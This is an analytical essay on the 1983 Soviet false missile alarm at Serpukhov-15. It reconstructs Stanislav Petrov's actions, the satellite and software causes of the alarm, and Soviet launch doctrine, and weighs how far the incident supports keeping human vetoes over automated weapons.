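# The 1983 Soviet False Missile Alarm as Evidence for Human Vetoes under Time Pressure

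## What is a human veto, and what was the Soviet warning system for?

The 1983 Soviet false missile alarm occurred in the early hours of 26 September, when Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The duty officer at the satellite control centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to the standard account, as summarised in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), his report averted a full-scale nuclear war.

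Podvig, a specialist in Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, thinks the standard account exaggerates the danger. It is still the best-known account, and advocates of human control over automated weapons often cite it as proof that a person with only minutes to decide can stop a machine's mistake. Whether it proves this depends on what the satellites were for and what Petrov's job allowed him to do.

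### How a missile warning comes about

An early-warning system is a set of satellites, radars and computers that detect a missile attack and report it to commanders. It is meant to leave enough time before the missiles land to work out the size and origin of the attack and choose a response. An intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and different instruments can detect it at different stages of its flight.

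A missile's engines burn for the first few minutes of flight. Their exhaust contains a lot of hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which glow in narrow infrared bands that a satellite sensor can detect from tens of thousands of kilometres away. Cold air contains the same gases and absorbs sunlight in the same bands, so the Earth looks fairly dark to the sensor and the missile stands out. But the lower atmosphere also hides the missile until it reaches 10 to 15 km or 30 to 40 km, depending on the band. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe this as a trade-off in which the designers gave up seeing the first minute or so of the flight to get fewer false alarms.

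Once the engines stop, the warheads coast through space and satellites can no longer track them, so radar has to take over. The Soviet Union had built its radars mostly around the edge of the country, where they could detect American warheads only after these had risen over the horizon. By then leaders might have up to 15 minutes left. Radar data are more informative than satellite data, though, because a computer can calculate from a warhead's path where it will fall. In the later Russian system, according to the retired Russian major general Vladimir Dvorkin (2015) in *Stabilizing Decisions*, satellites show where the missiles came from and how large the attack may be, and radars show where they are heading.

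Command centres then assess the reports. In 1983 the satellites sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a ground station about 70 km south-west of Moscow, where a computer searched for launches and graded the threat from a single target to a massive launch. The crew could also look at the picture from the sensors themselves. Reports went from there to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and finally to the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military. Some alarms apparently went up this chain automatically, and the human assessment followed.

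Satellites and radars work well together because they fail in different ways. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can look like a missile on an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a radar track. *Independent confirmation* is evidence from a sensor or source that does not share the first one's faults. American planners call the satellite-and-radar version "dual phenomenology". This confirmation takes time, and it came late for the Soviet Union, which, unlike the United States, had no radars well forward of its own borders.

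### What Oko added

The satellite system was called Oko, Russian for "eye", and the Soviet military formally accepted it for service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Each satellite followed an elongated orbit that carried it almost 40,000 km above northern Europe. From there, the American missile fields lay at the edge of the visible Earth, so a rising missile appeared against black space. Oko needed this view because its sensors could not pick out a missile against the ground.

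One satellite could monitor the missile fields for about six hours a day, so round-the-clock coverage needed at least four. The designers planned for nine, partly so that several would always be watching at once and sunlight would be unlikely to blind them all. Forden and colleagues report that nine were in orbit on the night of the false alarm. But *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), a reconstruction that draws on orbital data, gives seven working satellites from 1982 and the full nine only in 1987.

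Oko's record by then was poor. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite also carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and by the time engineers removed the charges in 1983, they had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites. Oko monitored American land-based missile fields but not missiles launched from submarines. The military's main requirement for the warning system as a whole was that it detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and it was not required to detect a single missile.

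Oko could give notice of a launch almost as soon as it happened. Forden and colleagues estimate that this was meant to extend the 15 minutes that radar allowed to perhaps 30. Podvig, who co-wrote that estimate, later argued that the satellites could confirm an attack but could not give Soviet leaders more time to decide. Both can be true if leaders would refuse to act until radar confirmed the attack, because their time to decide would still start when the warheads rose above the horizon. Dvorkin says that Russian launch decisions do wait for radar confirmation. The *decision window* is the time between a warning and the last moment at which a decision can still matter, and much of the argument over Petrov concerns how long his was.

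A warning system can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A *missed attack* is a real attack that the system fails to report, or that somebody dismisses as false. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If they raise the brightness at which a computer reports a launch, fewer sunlit clouds will set it off, but it will be more likely to miss a faint missile. Human judgment involves the same trade-off, because an officer who has the authority to dismiss false alarms can also dismiss a warning of a real attack.

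### What a government might do with a warning

The danger of a false alarm depends on how the government plans to respond to a warning, and there are three main options. *Launch on warning* means firing missiles on sensor reports alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. *Launch under attack* means firing during the attack, after the first explosions have confirmed it. *Deep second strike* means retaliating after the attack with whatever weapons survive.

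English usage of "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" is loose. A glossary by the American campaign group Back from the Brink (2025) lists both as other names for hair-trigger alert, though it notes that some analysts distinguish them, and the US Defense Department's definition of "launch under attack" amounts to launch on warning. Soviet planners distinguished the two. Gennady Khromov, who had worked for decades in the body that oversaw Soviet military industry, defined the Russian terms in handwritten notes that the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published. In his definition, launch under attack requires that some warheads have already hit their targets, which planners take as the definitive sign of an attack. Khromov adds that deep second strike was the primary option, partly because it allows more time to decide.

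Under launch on warning, the sensors provide the only evidence of an attack, so a false alarm that nobody catches can start a war. Under launch under attack, a government uses the warning to ready its forces and does not fire if no explosions follow. Under deep second strike, a government could in principle do without the warning if enough missiles, and the means to order their launch, survive.

Experts disagree about which of these the Soviet Union relied on in 1983. Khromov held that it never relied on launch on warning. The National Security Archive reports that the American analyst Bruce Blair believed both superpowers had come to depend on a hair-trigger posture. The American side is clearer. According to records that the National Security Archive (2019) published, successive administrations kept a prompt-launch approach despite critics inside the government who feared an accidental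 launch.

### Reporting, confirming, consenting, vetoing

People often say that Petrov "vetoed" a nuclear war. A *human veto* is a person's power to stop an action that a machine has proposed or will otherwise carry out. A person in a chain of command can also have other roles, and the easiest way to tell these roles apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

Someone whose job is **reporting** passes information to superiors. If that person stays silent, the superiors won't have it unless the machine has already sent it to them.

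**Confirming** a report means judging whether it is true. Without that judgement, superiors still have the report but must decide on their own how far to trust it.

If an action requires a person's **consent**, it does not go ahead when that person says nothing. The Soviet example is the *preliminary command*, which made it technically possible to send a launch order but was not itself a launch order. It needed the agreement of the national leadership, probably the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff together.

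With a **veto**, the action goes ahead unless somebody steps in. For example, a ship's gun might fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor beside it has a switch to turn it off.

The power to consent includes a veto in the broad sense, because a person whose consent is required can stop the machine's proposed action by refusing. But the default matters a great deal when time is short. If the sailor freezes, a gun that fires unless vetoed will fire, while a gun that needs the sailor's permission will not, and the ship may be sunk as a result.

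Both arrangements are also open to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. A sailor who has a working switch but trusts the gun's computer completely has hardly any veto in practice.

Petrov's duties that night seem at first to have been reporting and confirming, with his judgement passed on to others who would make the decisions. Showing that his judgement amounted to a veto would take a further argument that identified the action it stopped. In the 1980s, Soviet planners discussed a reserve command post that would order retaliation automatically if the leadership were dead, which was the closest they came to a machine in need of a veto in the strict sense. According to Podvig, the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated that way.

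### The autumn of 1983

The alarm came at a tense time. Fischer, in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, traces the Soviet fear of a surprise attack to 1981, when the KGB and military intelligence began a joint operation, RYAN, to look for signs of American preparations. In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its stations abroad that the work had become particularly urgent because the United States planned to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The KGB calculated that these could reach targets deep in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes, whereas missiles from the United States left roughly 20 minutes to react. In March President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a plan for a missile shield, which the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, denounced as a bid to disarm his country. On 1 September a Soviet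 fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had entered Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Petrov's alarm followed 25 days later. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that the Soviet war scare was more propaganda than real fear. Fischer thinks the fear was largely genuine, but also that no confrontation between the superpowers at the time was likely to grow into a full-scale nuclear war.

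### The argument from Petrov

The popular reading of the incident is that it was a near miss. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, written for the American broadcaster PBS, says that since the late 1970s Russian and American missile crews have each come close twice to launching in response to an attack that was not happening. Taken as a case for human vetoes, the reading becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

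1. The machine was wrong.
2. A human had the power to stop the consequences.
3. The human used that power within minutes.
4. People so placed usually will.
5. So automated weapons should keep such a person.

Nobody seriously disputes that the alarm was false. A Soviet commission reportedly traced the error to software that mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

The claim that a human had the power to stop the consequences is harder to establish, because it is partly about something that did not happen. It assumes that a different report from Petrov, or none at all, would have led to a launch or at least a step towards one. That depends heavily on whether Soviet leaders would have launched on warning. If they would have waited for explosions, there was much less for Petrov to stop. The claim that he used the power "within minutes" also depends on the facts, since what he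 did in those minutes might have been a veto or just a well-judged telephone call.

The fourth premise generalizes from one officer on one night, and the word "usually" covers both how often people reject false warnings and how often they reject true ones. The 1983 alarm is direct evidence only about false warnings. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right on 26 September, but would have dismissed a warning of a real attack too.

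Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because Oko differed from many automated weapons. It was a warning system that fired nothing, and several people stood between its computer and a missile launch. Many automated weapons have no such chain of people behind them, and some must fire within seconds to be useful. The consequences of error also differ. A government that can retaliate after absorbing an attack keeps that ability even if an officer wrongly dismisses the first warning, but a ship's crew that makes the same mistake may not get another chance to respond.

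## What happened at Serpukhov-15 on 26 September 1983?

The argument from Petrov starts with claims about a single night, and there is little evidence for them. According to Podvig, almost no documents exist on Soviet nuclear accidents and false alarms, so anyone who reconstructs one has to work from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Petrov is the main witness to the minutes in the control room, which he described to reporters two and three decades later. His story stayed broadly consistent across interviews. In an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig sees no reason to doubt it, although he doubts the conclusions others have drawn from it.

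### The alarm and the call

Petrov was a 44-year-old engineer whose regular job was deputy head of the department that looked after the warning system's algorithms and programs. He also worked 12-hour shifts at the control centre to stay familiar with the system, as Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) explains. According to *Cold War Hero to Visit the United States*, a page on a website that admirers set up in his honour, he was not originally due to be on duty that night.

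A Knight Ridder reporter interviewed Petrov for a story that the Sun Journal ran in December 2004. The reporter described a control room the size of a gymnasium, where 80 technicians and 40 officers worked below Petrov's command post on a mezzanine.

The siren went off shortly after midnight. A large red screen lit up with the word "launch", and the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov recalled sitting and staring at the screen for a few seconds (BBC, *Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). Down on the floor, people had jumped up and were looking at him. He told the Associated Press that he thought they were close to panic (The Times of Israel, *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, 2015). He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

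About a minute later, by his recollection, the siren sounded for a second missile, and then for a third, fourth and fifth. The computer changed its alert from "launch" to "missile strike". The wording varies between interviews, and the Sun Journal's "START" and "MISSILE ATTACK" are probably closer to what was on the screen, because *start* is the Russian word for a launch and the same two signals appear in GlobalSecurity.org's list of *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* for an incident in 1978. The satellite data placed the launches at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, one of the main American missile fields.

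Petrov himself had written the procedure for this situation. It required the duty officer to go by the computer's output and inform his superiors, but it set no limit on how long he could think first. Podvig reports that the crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. This made a broken component unlikely, but the program could still have been running as written and misinterpreting the satellite's signal, which is roughly what the investigators later decided had happened.

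The crew also included operators who watched the picture from the satellite's sensors directly, and they saw no missiles. Accounts of this check differ. The BBC calls the operators "satellite radar operators", although Oko did not use radar, and in the Times of Israel interview the ground radars failed to confirm the launch. Podvig describes a visual check of the satellite picture, which makes the most sense for the first few minutes, because warheads from Montana would not yet have risen over the radars' horizon. On his account, the first check used the same satellite as the computer, so it was not fully independent.

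Petrov then reported by telephone that the alarm was false. The Knight Ridder reporter wrote that his voice was firm, although Petrov later put his chances of being right at only 50-50. According to Podvig, the call went one level up, to the command post of the early-warning army. Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded the satellite unit, names the same destination in his recollections, published in a Russian volume of tributes to one of the generals involved (Pozdeev 2019, *Zona otvetstvennosti*, "Zone of Responsibility"). The BBC says Petrov called the headquarters of "the Soviet army", which may be a misunderstanding, since the early-warning force was itself called an army.

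After the call, Petrov could only wait. He told the BBC that 23 minutes later he realised nothing had happened, and that a real strike would have been evident by then. The Knight Ridder story gives 15 minutes. A missile from Montana would have needed 25 to 30 minutes, so both figures are plausible if he counted the 23 minutes from about the time of the alerts and the 15 from the call. But neither interview establishes when he called. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how long he took to decide, which is the figure that an argument about decisions under time pressure most needs.

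Sobinov reached the command post after Petrov had made his report and found analysts already investigating the cause. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence forces and is the subject of the tribute volume, arrived some time later. Sobinov told him that the unit had sent out false information and that Petrov and the crew had followed their instructions correctly. They also informed the system's general designer, Anatoly Savin, and the satellites' chief designer.

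### Why the computer reported missiles

Just after midnight near Moscow, it was still the afternoon of 25 September in Montana, and the missile fields were in daylight. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the view from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch. It was nearing the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km above a dark northern Europe, and from there the curve of the Earth compressed the United States into a thin line. They found that when the alarm sounded, the sun was almost directly behind the Malmstrom missile field as seen from the satellite.

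The designers had chosen this low, grazing view partly because sunlight on such a path crosses a lot of air, which absorbs most of it in Oko's infrared bands. High clouds weaken this protection because they lie above most of that air, so less of the sunlight they reflect is absorbed.

A cloud usually scatters sunlight in every direction, so very little of it reaches any one satellite. But near the autumn equinox, which falls a few days before 26 September, the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite could line up so that a cloud acted like a mirror and sent a much stronger reflection towards the sensor. On this explanation, the alerts came one after another because different patches of cloud began to reflect in turn.

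Forden and colleagues call this a guess. The alignment is the firmest part, because anyone with the satellite's orbital data can recalculate it. They assume the cloud was there and cite no weather record for Malmstrom that afternoon. They find some support in the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began in 1984 to keep one warning satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic. There it stayed above one spot on the Earth and saw the missile fields from a very different angle. At any given moment at least one of the two views would be free of reflections, so each could serve as a check on the other. Engineers who blamed reflected sunlight would have wanted this second view, but the Soviet Union might have added it simply to improve Oko's coverage.

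The Soviet commission blamed the software's handling of difficult lighting, according to Podvig, who cites a memoir by Votintsev, one of the inquiry's leaders. In Pozdeev's reprint of Votintsev's recollections, however, the fault was a program that its developers had not finished adapting to "heightened solar activity". That phrase normally refers to flares and other disturbances on the sun, not to sunlight at an awkward angle.

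Yevgeny Gavrilin, then a colonel representing the part of the Defence Ministry that had ordered the system, gives a fuller account. He describes three days and nights of argument in a sub-commission near Serpukhov, chaired by Votintsev. The satellite was still in orbit, so the group had, at best, some recorded telemetry to examine. Gavrilin argued that the false alarm came as the satellite's field of view crossed the line between day and night, and that the sudden change in light had dazzled the sensor. He wanted the engineers to collect data on many such crossings and adjust the program to allow for them. Votintsev agreed with great reluctance, and the members signed.

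Gavrilin's account does not mention clouds, but it is close to that of Forden and colleagues. They place the line between night and day across the North Pole at the time of the alarm, and Cosmos 1382 was facing Montana across the Arctic. In both accounts, sunlight reached the sensor in a way the program could not handle. The software finding is also compatible with the cloud explanation, because reflected sunlight would explain why the sensor registered something bright, and the flaw in the program explains why the computer classified it as a missile. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the system's designers took particular pride in having computers make this assessment instead of people.

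Petrov himself told TIME that a six-month investigation had traced the alarm to the sun's reflection in some clouds. If he was reporting what the Soviet investigators found, they had independently reached the same conclusion as the Western analysts. But TIME published the remark long after Forden and colleagues' 2000 article, and Votintsev and Gavrilin, who both took part in the inquiry, don't mention clouds, so Petrov may have been repeating an explanation he had read since. The Knight Ridder story adds that the military blamed computer assembly technicians in Moldova and moved the assembly work to Ukraine, whereas Votintsev and Gavrilin both blame the program.

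It is fairly safe to conclude that sunlight caused the alarm and that the software failed to recognise it. The sunlight probably reflected off high cloud above Malmstrom, which remains the best published explanation of why the alarm happened on that night and at that hour.

### Where the accounts conflict

Only one of the four Soviet officers whose recollections bear on the night was in the control room when the siren sounded. Sobinov arrived after the call, Votintsev came later still, and Gavrilin joined the inquiry afterwards. All of them had a stake in how the event was remembered, and they contradict one another even on points that should have been easy to remember. Votintsev says General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff chaired the commission, while Gavrilin says it was Vitaly Shabanov, a deputy defence minister. Sobinov says Savin, the general designer, came to the site for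 a meeting, but Gavrilin remembers that Savin was on holiday and that his absence made the work harder.

They also disagree about the defence minister's reaction. In Votintsev's version, Dmitry Ustinov accepted the commission's report without questions or reprimands. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's summary of a semi-official history of the warning forces, he had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. These disagreements don't change the main events, but they show that a single recollected detail is weak evidence.

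**Did Petrov report the alarm?** In the popular version, he kept quiet. The BBC article says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, in breach of his instructions. The same article later says he called headquarters to report a system malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action".

The evidence that Petrov made a report is much stronger. He described the call in several interviews, and Sobinov, who had no reason to flatter him, confirms it. The confusion probably arises because Petrov declined to report *an attack*, which is easy to shorten to declining to report. The difference matters for the argument about vetoes, since an officer who passes on his honest assessment is doing his job, whereas hiding an alarm would take a decision away from his superiors. Sobinov also insists that Petrov followed the instructions, which counts against the idea that he disobeyed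 orders.

**Did the alarm go up the chain without him?** The answer determines what his superiors knew before he called.

There is good evidence that the false alarm passed from the satellite centre to the early-warning army, the first step. Sobinov recalls that his unit's command post sent out information about launches from the United States, and that Petrov then reported it as false. The list of *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* supports this account. Votintsev instead credits Petrov with stopping the false information before it reached the early-warning command post. But Votintsev was in overall command, and his version, in which his men caught the error at once, reflected well on them. Sobinov was closer to the event and had less reason to admit that false data had got out, so his version deserves more trust.

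Sources disagree about whether the alarm reached higher command. Gavrilin writes that the error the investigators examined stayed inside the system and never reached the country's main command posts, and the list on GlobalSecurity.org likewise records no false warning sent to them. According to Podvig, the alarm apparently passed automatically through the entire chain to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed. Russia Matters, which draws mainly on *The Dead Hand*, journalist David Hoffman's history of the Cold War arms race, also reports that the alerts went to the General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues consider this possible because Petrov's later account suggests that people there were calling him for more information.

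Both sides could be right if they mean different things by "warning". A raw alert might have reached the General Staff even if the early-warning army never issued the formal, validated warning that Gavrilin had in mind. Podvig adds that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. More likely than not, senior officers knew of the alarm before Petrov told them it was false, but nobody has produced a log or message that would prove it.

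**How many missiles did the computer report?** Petrov always said five, and most later writers follow him. Votintsev writes of a false conclusion about a *mass* launch, Sobinov recalls "single missiles", and Gavrilin describes a false warning of the highest degree of danger. These accounts can be partly reconciled, because the alert rose to the level of a missile attack and somebody who remembered only that level might well think of a mass launch. Petrov's best-known reason for disbelieving the alarm was that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, so he had cause both to remember the number and to stress it. Sobinov's recollection supports Petrov's, and Sobinov had no part in making him famous.

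The semi-official history places the episode in July 1983, a date the Russian Nuclear Forces Project treats as a possible error. Votintsev's recollections, as reprinted by Pozdeev, give the same date, so the mistake may have spread from one to the other. The history's author, Nikolai Zavaliy, had been chief of staff of the early-warning army, which Votintsev oversaw.

September is almost certainly right. Sobinov dates the night to 25–26 September and connects it with his first meeting with Votintsev as commander of the unit. A 1993 Russian newspaper article had the same date in its title. The reflection that Forden and colleagues describe also requires the sun to be near its equinox position, as it is in late September but not in July. This is weaker evidence, because they started from the September date and looked for an explanation that fit it.

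Forden and colleagues gave a figure of nine satellites, which Russia Matters repeats, but this is probably too high, because Podvig, who co-wrote their article, has since settled on seven. The number makes little difference to what happened in the control room, because every account that names a satellite names Cosmos 1382, including Libak (2004), a Danish interview with Petrov in *Nuclear War*.

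**When did the public learn of it?** English-language accounts sometimes say that Votintsev disclosed the incident in 1998. He did disclose it, but in 1993, when his memoir came out in a Russian military history journal. Sobinov thinks the memoir may have prompted Dmitry Likhanov's article that year in the newspaper *Sovershenno sekretno* ("Top Secret"). Petrov told the BBC that he had kept silent for ten years, which also suggests 1993. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports that Russian journalists tracked him down in the mid-1990s. The 1998 date probably reflects when Western media took up the story. The BBC reported it in October 1998 and the *Washington Post* in February 1999.

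The delay before the first public accounts weakens the evidence. Nobody outside the military could ask questions until ten years later, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. Most of the interviews took place after Petrov had become "the man who saved the world", so reporters were asking about his reputation as well as the night itself. The core of his account has still held up well. The unit's commander confirms the date, the false alarm, the crew's conduct and the call, even though he resents the fame that followed. We have only Petrov's word for what he thought, how long he took and what he saw on the screen.

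### What happened to Petrov

Petrov recalled that Votintsev commended him immediately after the incident. Sobinov writes that the general listened to the report without reproaching anyone and later remarked that Petrov had acted competently. In his memoir, Votintsev calls Petrov a true professional. The Times of Israel interview, however, reports that Petrov's commanding officer did not support him at the time. It may refer to the weeks that followed, when the tone changed.

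A commission of senior officers then questioned Petrov and, according to Russia Matters, pressed him hard on why he had not written down the details as they happened. The Knight Ridder reporter explains that Petrov had the intercom in one hand and the telephone in the other during the crisis. He received an official reprimand a few days later. He told the BBC it was for the logbook, not for his decision about the alarm.

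Petrov believed that the investigators had wanted to make him a scapegoat. According to Forden and colleagues, he thought they tried to blame human error because they did not want to admit that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. Gavrilin's account of the inquiry gives this some support. He writes that the general designer's representatives did everything they could to clear themselves and blame the unit's personnel for operating the system poorly. Votintsev and his officers pushed just as hard to show that the crew was innocent and that the fault lay with the people who had ordered and built the system.

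Money may have made such disputes worse. Votintsev recalls that when a satellite failed, the firms responsible had to pay the Defence Ministry about three million roubles, and each firm blamed the others. He adds that some chief designers also tried to blame the crews, though he exempts Savin. So Petrov was probably right that some people on the inquiry wanted to blame the men on duty, but the commission's reported finding was a software fault.

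Petrov received no reward either. In a 2004 interview, he said that if the military had honoured him, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the failure. The influential scientists who had designed the system were the most exposed. The Associated Press gave much the same reason, that a reward would have revealed the satellites' failure.

Accounts of Petrov's later career differ. According to the admirers' website, the incident destroyed his career and his health. Petrov told Knight Ridder that his superiors had not persecuted him and that he had kept working command shifts in the bunker, though the military denied him further promotion. He left the service in 1984 for a technical division that worked on satellites and retired in 1993 to look after his sick wife. When she died, he had to borrow money for the funeral, and he worked as a security guard on a building site to pay it back.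 Reporters who visited him in the 2000s and 2010s found him living on a small pension in a run-down flat in Fryazino, outside Moscow.

Petrov's recognition came from abroad. The Association of World Citizens, a peace organisation, gave him an award in 2004, and he travelled to the United States in 2006 to receive another at the United Nations. Sobinov dismisses the whole business as political speculation, intended to play up a Russian military threat and justify tighter control over Russia's nuclear forces. Petrov said in 2004 that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism, and that he had been in the right place at the right moment. He died in 2017, aged 77, but his death didn't become widely known until about four months later.

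## Could Petrov's report have started or stopped a nuclear war?

Petrov could not launch a missile or block a launch. His report could change events only through his superiors, so its importance depends on who they were, what other information they had and how much evidence they wanted before they would fire.

### The chain above Petrov

Three more military command posts stood between Petrov's control room and the Soviet leadership. Podvig has reconstructed what each could do with a warning, though he is unsure of several details.

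Petrov's post belonged to the division that ran the satellites. His crew could check their equipment, look at the sensor picture and add their own assessment to the computer's alert. The radars belonged to other divisions, and nobody at Serpukhov-15 had authority over any weapon.

The command post of the early-warning army, one level up, received reports from both the satellite and radar divisions, so its officers were better placed to compare them. They passed the information on with their own assessment. They could also cancel an alarm, as they did in 1978 after a radar unit sent training data by mistake.

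Above the army was the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which in 1983 were a separate service. Podvig thinks one or both of these posts may have had to confirm an alarm before it could reach the General Staff. If so, their officers could stop a false alarm by not confirming it. But the most serious alarms may have gone straight up the chain, with the assessments sent afterwards, and then the officers could only correct a message their superiors already had.

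The General Staff's command centre was the lowest level that could act on a warning as well as judge it. In a crisis it could probably raise the forces' readiness on its own. Once its officers had validated an alarm, the duty officer would use a secure network called Kavkaz to set up a conference call between the country's leaders, probably the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to respond, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals called Cheget, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases".

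Podvig thinks the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian arms-control analyst, described a similar arrangement for the Yeltsin years in a PBS interview. The president would send his code, the defence minister would add another, and the chief of the General Staff would reportedly add a third.

Bruce Blair, a researcher and former American missile launch officer, thought the leaders' agreement was less of a barrier. In Frontline's *Bruce Blair*, a television interview about the Russian arsenal after the Cold War, he said that the code in a leader's briefcase only gave permission, while the General Staff held the launch codes and could use them without it. Both men may be right, since the procedure can require the leaders' consent even if the equipment does not enforce it.

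Blair also dated the briefcases to the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union expected Pershing II missiles in Europe. Neither he nor Podvig establishes that Andropov had one by September 1983, so the procedure that night may have differed in its details.

### Why a launch order would have waited

According to Podvig, the Soviet command system in peacetime physically could not carry out a launch order until the leaders gave a preliminary command. That command launched nothing, so they could give it on fairly weak evidence. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only after that could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide against it. Drawing on an interview with Khromov, Podvig thinks they might have treated a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, as an accident.

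Waiting for the first explosions would have been reckless if they could kill everyone with the power to order retaliation. The preliminary command therefore authorised a reserve command post to give the order, provided that it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central post were lost. A backup system called Perimeter could use special missiles to send the launch command directly to the silos. Leaders who gave the preliminary command in time did not have to launch early to ensure that someone could retaliate.

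The thinking behind this went back to the late 1960s, when rival missile designers argued over the purpose of Soviet forces in a dispute insiders called the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending a deep second strike. Planners also considered launch on warning at that time and rejected it.

Soviet radars stood too close to home to give leaders time to decide. Podvig (2003) adds in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that the radar network did not cover approaches from the north and north-west. The military apparently accepted this gap because a massive attack could not have escaped every radar, and enough Soviet missiles would survive a small attack to retaliate.

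The planners also expected many missiles to survive a large attack. The Soviet Union had put them in hardened silos, and American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of these. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. On these figures, the Soviet Union was under little pressure to launch its missiles before they were destroyed.

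By 1983 the Soviet Union had begun to move towards launch under attack. This meant firing while enemy warheads were still landing, so engineers had to build missiles that could take off after a warhead had hit the silo next door. Khromov recalled that the programme, especially the electronics, cost as much as the hardened silos had in the early 1970s. Even this faster option, as he defined it, could not be used until the first warheads had exploded.

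This is good evidence of what the designers intended, because Podvig's main informants are Khromov, who took part in many of the decisions, and Valery Yarynich, who wrote a book on Soviet nuclear command and control. It is weaker evidence of what frightened leaders would have done. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a true launch on warning. As he understands it, nobody could skip the preliminary command, but leaders who had already given it could in principle have ordered a launch without waiting. No public commitment ruled this out either, since neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly adopted a strategy of retaliating only after an attack (Carnegie Endowment, 2015).

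Podvig has also been more cautious in the past. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006), he wrote that both superpowers had apparently thought a launch-on-warning option worth the risk. He explained why a false warning is harder to guard against than other accidents. A faulty component or an unauthorised launch attempt produces an unusual sequence of events that engineers can design the system to block, but after a false warning, people and machines do exactly what they would do in a real attack. He concluded that an accidental launch of this kind was extremely unlikely but possible, even in peacetime. The article mainly concerns the forces of the 2000s, but its point about false warnings applies equally to 1983.

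### Would somebody else have caught the error?

Podvig concludes that officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false whatever Petrov said, though in 2022 he called this certain. He argues there is no evidence that the higher command centres were prepared to treat the alarm as a real attack, or that the General Staff was thinking of acting on it. Operators knew the warning system was unreliable, and earlier false alarms had reached the General Staff without setting off the launch procedure.

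The small number of missiles was also a reason to doubt the alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, Russian experts have said that their doctrine for launch under attack requires the detection of a massive strike, although some Western analysts believe a smaller one would be enough. Five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, and officers at any level could have seen that without a call from Petrov.

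The lack of evidence that anyone above Petrov took the alarm seriously doesn't prove that his report made no difference. He reported the alarm as false soon after it sounded, and his superiors had that report when they decided what to do. They may have stayed calm because they believed him, or they may have been ready to dismiss the alarm anyway. The earlier false alarms are equally inconclusive if someone quickly reported those as mistakes too. Only records from the higher command posts could settle the question, and none have come to light.

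Podvig's argument about the radars is stronger. Whatever Petrov had reported, officers at the early-warning army would have been waiting for warheads to rise over the horizon, and none would have appeared. The radar network had gaps, so the absence of a radar detection could not completely rule out five missiles, but it could rule out the kind of attack that would have forced Soviet leaders to respond quickly.

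### The case that Soviet leaders would have fired

Blair took the opposite view, arguing in a 2000 television interview that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had been told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to respond. He thought the whole Soviet system, not only Andropov or the KGB, expected an attack that autumn and was ready to retaliate very quickly. He called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

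Blair (2014) explains this view in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. He argues that neither superpower could risk absorbing an attack before retaliating, because a small number of warheads could kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. The United States hedged against this by allowing some generals and admirals to order a launch if the president could not. Soviet political culture ruled that out, so Soviet leaders dug deep bunkers, built the "dead hand" to order retaliation if they were killed, and, according to Blair, followed the Americans in adopting launch on warning. Blair adds that planners on both sides doubted that any of these methods would work and so came to prefer striking first in a crisis.

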